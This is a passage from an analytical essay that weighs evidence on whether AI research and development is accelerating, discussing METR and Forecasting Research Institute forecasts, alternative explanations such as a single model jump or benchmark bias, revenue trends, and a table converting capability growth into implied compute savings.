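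METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a more formal forecast, which is still open. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029 effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. The median probability was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that post-training was the most likely part to accelerate and that physical compute was unlikely to.

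Their definition of effective compute avoids some problems with text prediction and benchmarks. It measures how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts decides when two models are equally capable, based on the models' economic value. This makes the question more relevant but harder to resolve, and some participants seem to have understood it differently from others.

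METR's doubling does not meet that threshold because it covers one year at one company. But the forecasters' baseline is older and slower than METR's, and Anthropic's recent pace was already more than three times that of the public index before April 2024. If that pace lasts another year and spreads to the industry, the probabilities of 8 and 20 percent will look low. The medians were also imprecise, since there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

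### Other explanations for the acceleration

The apparent acceleration may be a single large jump. The scores of Anthropic's released models alone fit the old rate fairly well, with one jump when Mythos appeared. A larger model could produce such a jump once without making later progress any faster. However, the unreleased models' scores kept climbing steeply after the jump, which is evidence against this explanation. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope, the newer slope was still 1.63 times the older one. This compromise seems reasonable, but it relies on few models and on a guess about which of the unreleased ones belong to the larger size class.

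New training methods could also have sped up progress temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early-2026 data, calculates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and developers can no longer expand it cheaply. METR saw no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, and no bottleneck that seemed likely to cause one within 12 months. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and the prediction extends through 2027.

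The index may exaggerate the change, because most of its tasks have checkable answers. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations, which are that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first would mean that part of the doubling was only a correction of an unusually slow start. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the assessment, lists the slow start among METR's reasons why the estimate could be too high. It also lists reasons why the estimate could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had risen further and that the index had sometimes understated practical effects.

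Revenue is an imperfect check on acceleration, though it does not depend on benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company is growing faster than before.

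### From capability to efficiency

Faster growth in capability is not a direct measurement of algorithmic efficiency. The *Rosetta Stone* figures for the period after April 2024 (0.69 units a year, about 0.25 of them from compute) allow a rough conversion. If compute kept contributing 0.25, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms and data:

| Growth in capability, relative to 2024–25 | Contribution of algorithms and data, relative to 2024–25 | Implied annual compute saving |
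|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14-fold |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 47-fold |
| 2 | 2.6 | about 830-fold |
| 3 | 4.1 | about 50,000-fold |

The middle column is useful for judging *AI 2027* because the scenario's multiplier applies only to algorithms. METR's central estimate is that progress in algorithms and data became 2.6 times as fast. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone multiplied the rate by about 2.3, slightly above the scenario's figure for the end of 2026. Given the range of 1.3 to 3 in the first column, AI's multiplier could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.5.

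The last column should not be taken literally. An 830-fold saving would let a developer match a leading model a year later with about a thousandth of the training compute, and nobody has shown a general rate close to that. The conversion probably fails because recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning, and a larger pre-training run might not reproduce them at any realistic size. Anthropic's internal efficiency records could be used to measure the saving directly, but METR's published headline findings are about capability.
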